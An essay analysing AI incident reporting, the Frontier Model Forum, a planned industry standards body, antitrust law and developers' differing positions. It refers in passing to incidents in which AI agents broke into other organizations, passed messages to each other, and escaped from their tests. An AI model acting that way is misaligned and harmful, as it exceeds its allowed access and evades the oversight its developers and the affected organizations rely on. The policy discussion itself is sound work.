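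The worry about deadlines doesn't apply well to California, which asks for only a short description and doesn't require a cause. OpenAI's delay in telling the Australian government about its Medicare breach shows that waiting for an analysis to finish can delay the warning. A brief notice followed by a fuller report would warn regulators early without forcing engineers to guess the cause.

The case for keeping near-miss reporting voluntary is more serious. Mandatory reporting could hide important reports among trivial ones, and companies might stop volunteering early warnings if each one could lead to a penalty. But the voluntary channel doesn't seem to have helped much in the summer of 2026, though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all belonged to it for more than a year. Anthropic found its break-ins after a competitor's press statement, and Google's came to light through an outside testing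 firm. GovAI later recommended that governments require companies to report near misses. The federal guidance of October left such reports voluntary, which is closer to what the Forum wanted but doesn't show that the Forum influenced it.

Some members have gone further and backed regulation on their own. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, before it became law. OpenAI has asked California for stronger rules on monitoring. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said the company would support "whatever we can get through," including a federal framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

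Meta refused in 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which contains the European reporting deadlines. The Forum's other five members signed it.

Sabel and colleagues expect a trade association to face this kind of pressure from both sides, and both Anthropic and Meta could accept a brief as cautious as the Forum's. Timing could also explain the caution. Several of the stronger statements came after the summer's incidents, when the Forum might also have written a different brief.

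Broader business lobbies have other concerns. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. A company can report an incident to a regulator without settling that question, which concerns how much competitors may cooperate.

### A standards body without a government behind it

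Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up an organization of their own. They had begun discussing it before Amodei published his essay on September 12, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

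Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that its standards would cover how companies test unreleased models, how they report safety incidents, and how outside auditors are certified. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the body would work out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made.

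The companies originally planned to do this with the government. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body with American government backing, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The White House drafted an executive order for a body run jointly with industry. 李 recounts that the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new oversight, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

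The model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies' plan has no government supervisor, and the companies have not said what the body could do to a member that broke its rules. Without a legal duty to belong, a developer facing punishment could leave, as members of Norway's offshore forums and the American oil lobby's safety center can.

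In September, the working group was still discussing whether the body should test models itself. The Commerce Department's AI center already does some testing, but some members of the group thought it had too few resources. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, though 李 cautions that the companies had not yet contacted everyone on their lists. If Barnes took the post, she would advise an organization that certifies auditors while leading a group that inspects the companies behind it. The body would need rules for such conflicts of interest, because few people outside the companies have the necessary expertise.

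By early December the companies apparently still hadn't launched the new body. They had meanwhile made an overlapping promise to the White House. A former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies for the American government examined the wording of this promise, the White House Accord, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Most of the Accord describes what the signers "believe" each company "should" do. The word "will" appears only at the end, where they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings include Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which signed the Accord but are not planning the new body.

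One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that founding such organizations doesn't necessarily solve anything, and that companies and policymakers sometimes do it to respond to public worry. The Forum's members do exchange useful information about jailbreaks and threats, but after three years the Forum has no public record of members telling each other about their own accidents.

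### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, such as by fixing prices or holding back output. Amodei's essay made this an urgent question by proposing that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver and had already been talking to Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

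The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the two men seem to have had different kinds of discussion between companies in mind. If one company tells another how its agents passed messages to each other and how it stopped them, customers lose nothing. If the same companies agree to delay their next models until March, they have restricted output, even if they had a good reason. Amodei's plan requires some agreements of this kind, while incident reporting mostly requires companies to share information.

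Existing policy supports this distinction. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered information such as attack signatures and defensive measures, not prices, customers or strategic plans. The statement doesn't settle whether AI companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

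Several officials have said that ordinary safety work needs no exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any AI company that had a concern. But FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the combination could protect them from new competitors.

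A full incident report may still contain sensitive information, because explaining what went wrong might require a company to describe an unreleased model, its capabilities and its planned release date. A neutral recipient could remove those details before passing on the lesson, as NASA removes names from pilots' reports. The Justice Department can also review a proposed arrangement in advance and say whether it would object, and it would be sensible for the new standards body to request such a review.

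Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. NDTV Profit reported in September that the text had gone into an annual defense bill. The exemption might encourage cautious lawyers to approve more sharing. But if current law already allows most of this sharing, the exemption won't make companies want to describe their own mistakes, because it wouldn't protect them from victims' lawsuits.

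### Developers outside the leading group

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the sharpest objection from a smaller developer. He called Amodei's plan the latest of several attempts by established Silicon Valley companies to shape regulation, and wrote that the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies."

Gomez has a business interest in saying so, because Cohere competes with these companies, but the worry is reasonable. The proposed body would decide which models count as frontier models and which auditors are acceptable. Even if membership were voluntary, large customers could demand its certificate, or a government could write its standards into law, as the Interior Department did with the oil lobby's standards. A company that had no part in writing the standards would then have to follow them.

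Incident reporting poses less of this danger than testing or auditing. The American state laws apply only to developers of extremely large models, and California can fine only the biggest companies among them. A company needs few staff to write a short report, though it may need many to monitor its agents well enough to notice an incident. A rule that also required this monitoring would cost small developers much more.

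The European Commission's list of signatories to the EU code includes Cohere, which Gomez co-founded, and Mistral, a French company that releases the weights of many of its models. Their signatures may commit them to little, because the code's reporting rules cover only models that pose systemic risk. But Cohere was willing to sign rules that a public authority had organized, after a process open to hundreds of participants, while Gomez objected to rules from three competitors. His position therefore does not show that small companies resist being exposed.

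Meta, which is neither small nor excluded, objects for a different reason. Zuckerberg thinks developers already have enough incentive to build safely. According to ETV Bharat, the company argues that no single public or private body should govern AI and that each developer should take responsibility for its own products. Huang, whose company sells the chips most developers use, has likewise said market forces are enough to let companies innovate safely.

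A company has strong reasons to avoid a disaster that would drive away its customers, but it can act on them only for hazards it knows about. Anthropic had as much incentive as anyone to avoid breaking into other organizations, yet it broke into some and didn't know for three months. The incentive to build safely also gives a company no reason to warn its competitors.

Anthropic and OpenAI could search their own records for incidents because their models ran on computers they controlled or could monitor. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't see what most users do with them after release, so they will learn of many incidents from the news, if at all. This is a good reason to give these developers different duties after release, but not to exempt their own training and testing, where most of the incidents of 2026 happened and where they can keep records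 as well as anyone.

The planned standards body would avoid the problem at first. 李 reports that the organizers don't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most open-source developers, although its standards could apply to them later if their models reach the threshold. Some people in the industry fear that open-source developers will then be bound by rules they had little chance to influence.

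Chinese developers are even further outside these sharing arrangements. None belongs to the Forum, and the Banks–Schiff bill lists Chinese companies among the threats that American companies should warn each other about. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies." Engineers at Chinese companies, however, may well want to know how American agents escaped from their tests, since their own agents could do the same.

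Governments may open a channel before the companies do. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the White House's steps toward an incident reporting hotline with China. A hotline could help in an emergency that crosses borders. It is doubtful whether it would also carry the less urgent reports that engineers learn from, particularly while each government regards the other's AI industry as a rival.

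### Earlier agreement and what came of it

The field agreed in principle on incident reporting years ago. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 proposed practices for leading developers, and 51 replied. On average, they agreed with every item, including that developers should report accidents and near misses to governments and to each other. Respondents from AI companies agreed more strongly than the others did.

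That result is limited because the experts had an interest in AI safety, nearly half of those invited didn't answer, and nobody asked the respondents to weigh reporting against the risk of a lawsuit or a lost customer. It is still good evidence that the later silence didn't come from disagreement with the idea.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the 2024 proposal that suggested legal protection and a returnable deposit, sought to formalize this kind of agreement. Developers would report safety-critical information to governments, other companies and independent experts. Rough versions of all three channels now exist. State and European laws require some reports to governments, the Forum's members share some information with each other, and outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It is hard to say how much the proposal influenced any of them.

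Legislators have adopted the duty to report without the incentives that were supposed to make companies candid. None of the four reporting laws takes a deposit from developers or protects them from lawsuits over what they report. Legislators may have had good reasons, since protecting an AI company from lawsuits by its victims would be hard to defend to voters.

The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. The institute has its own views on how fast AI should advance, but it criticizes companies that support common standards as well as one that rejects them.

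### Capability, business model or political strategy?

The companies' positions don't line up neatly with any one explanation.

| | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord | Public position on common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Member | Signed | Planning the standards body; wants new laws and a narrow antitrust waiver |
| OpenAI | Member | Signed | Planning the standards body; supports federal bills; sees no need for a waiver |
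| Google | Member | Signed | Planning the standards body; first proposed one with government backing |
| Meta | Member | Signed | Rejects industry-wide coordination |
| xAI | Not a member | Signed | Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay |
| Nvidia | Not a member | Signed | Prefers to rely on market forces |
| Cohere | Not a member | Did not sign | Objects to leading companies writing the rules |

Capability does not clearly explain the companies' positions. Sabel and colleagues use the term to mean a firm's skill at finding and correcting its own hazards, which nobody has measured across these companies. The three companies planning the standards body build the strongest models, but that takes a different skill. Their positions also don't fit the theory, which predicts that capable firms will prefer their own internal systems. These three want common rules, while Meta, which can afford any internal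 system, wants each company to look after itself.

Business models explain somewhat more. Nvidia sells more chips when developers build faster, and a company that releases its model weights has more reason to oppose rules that assume it can monitor its users. But Mistral and Meta have both released open weights and made opposite decisions about the EU code.

Market position and political strategy fit the companies' positions best. The leaders gain if everyone follows standards that the leaders wrote and already meet, and companies outside the group object most strongly to the leaders' role in writing them. Musk's endorsement is an exception, although praising an essay did not commit xAI to anything. Strategy also explains why a company can take different positions in different places. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed an accord that promises joint work on standards, while its chief executive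 argues against industry-wide coordination. Both the membership and the accord leave Meta free to decide what it will do.

However, these disagreements over rules are a poor predictor of what companies actually report. On September 15, Lehane described several weeks of safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Google had by then known for well over a month that Gemini had broken into three companies, but it did not tell the public until September 18, after a newspaper asked.
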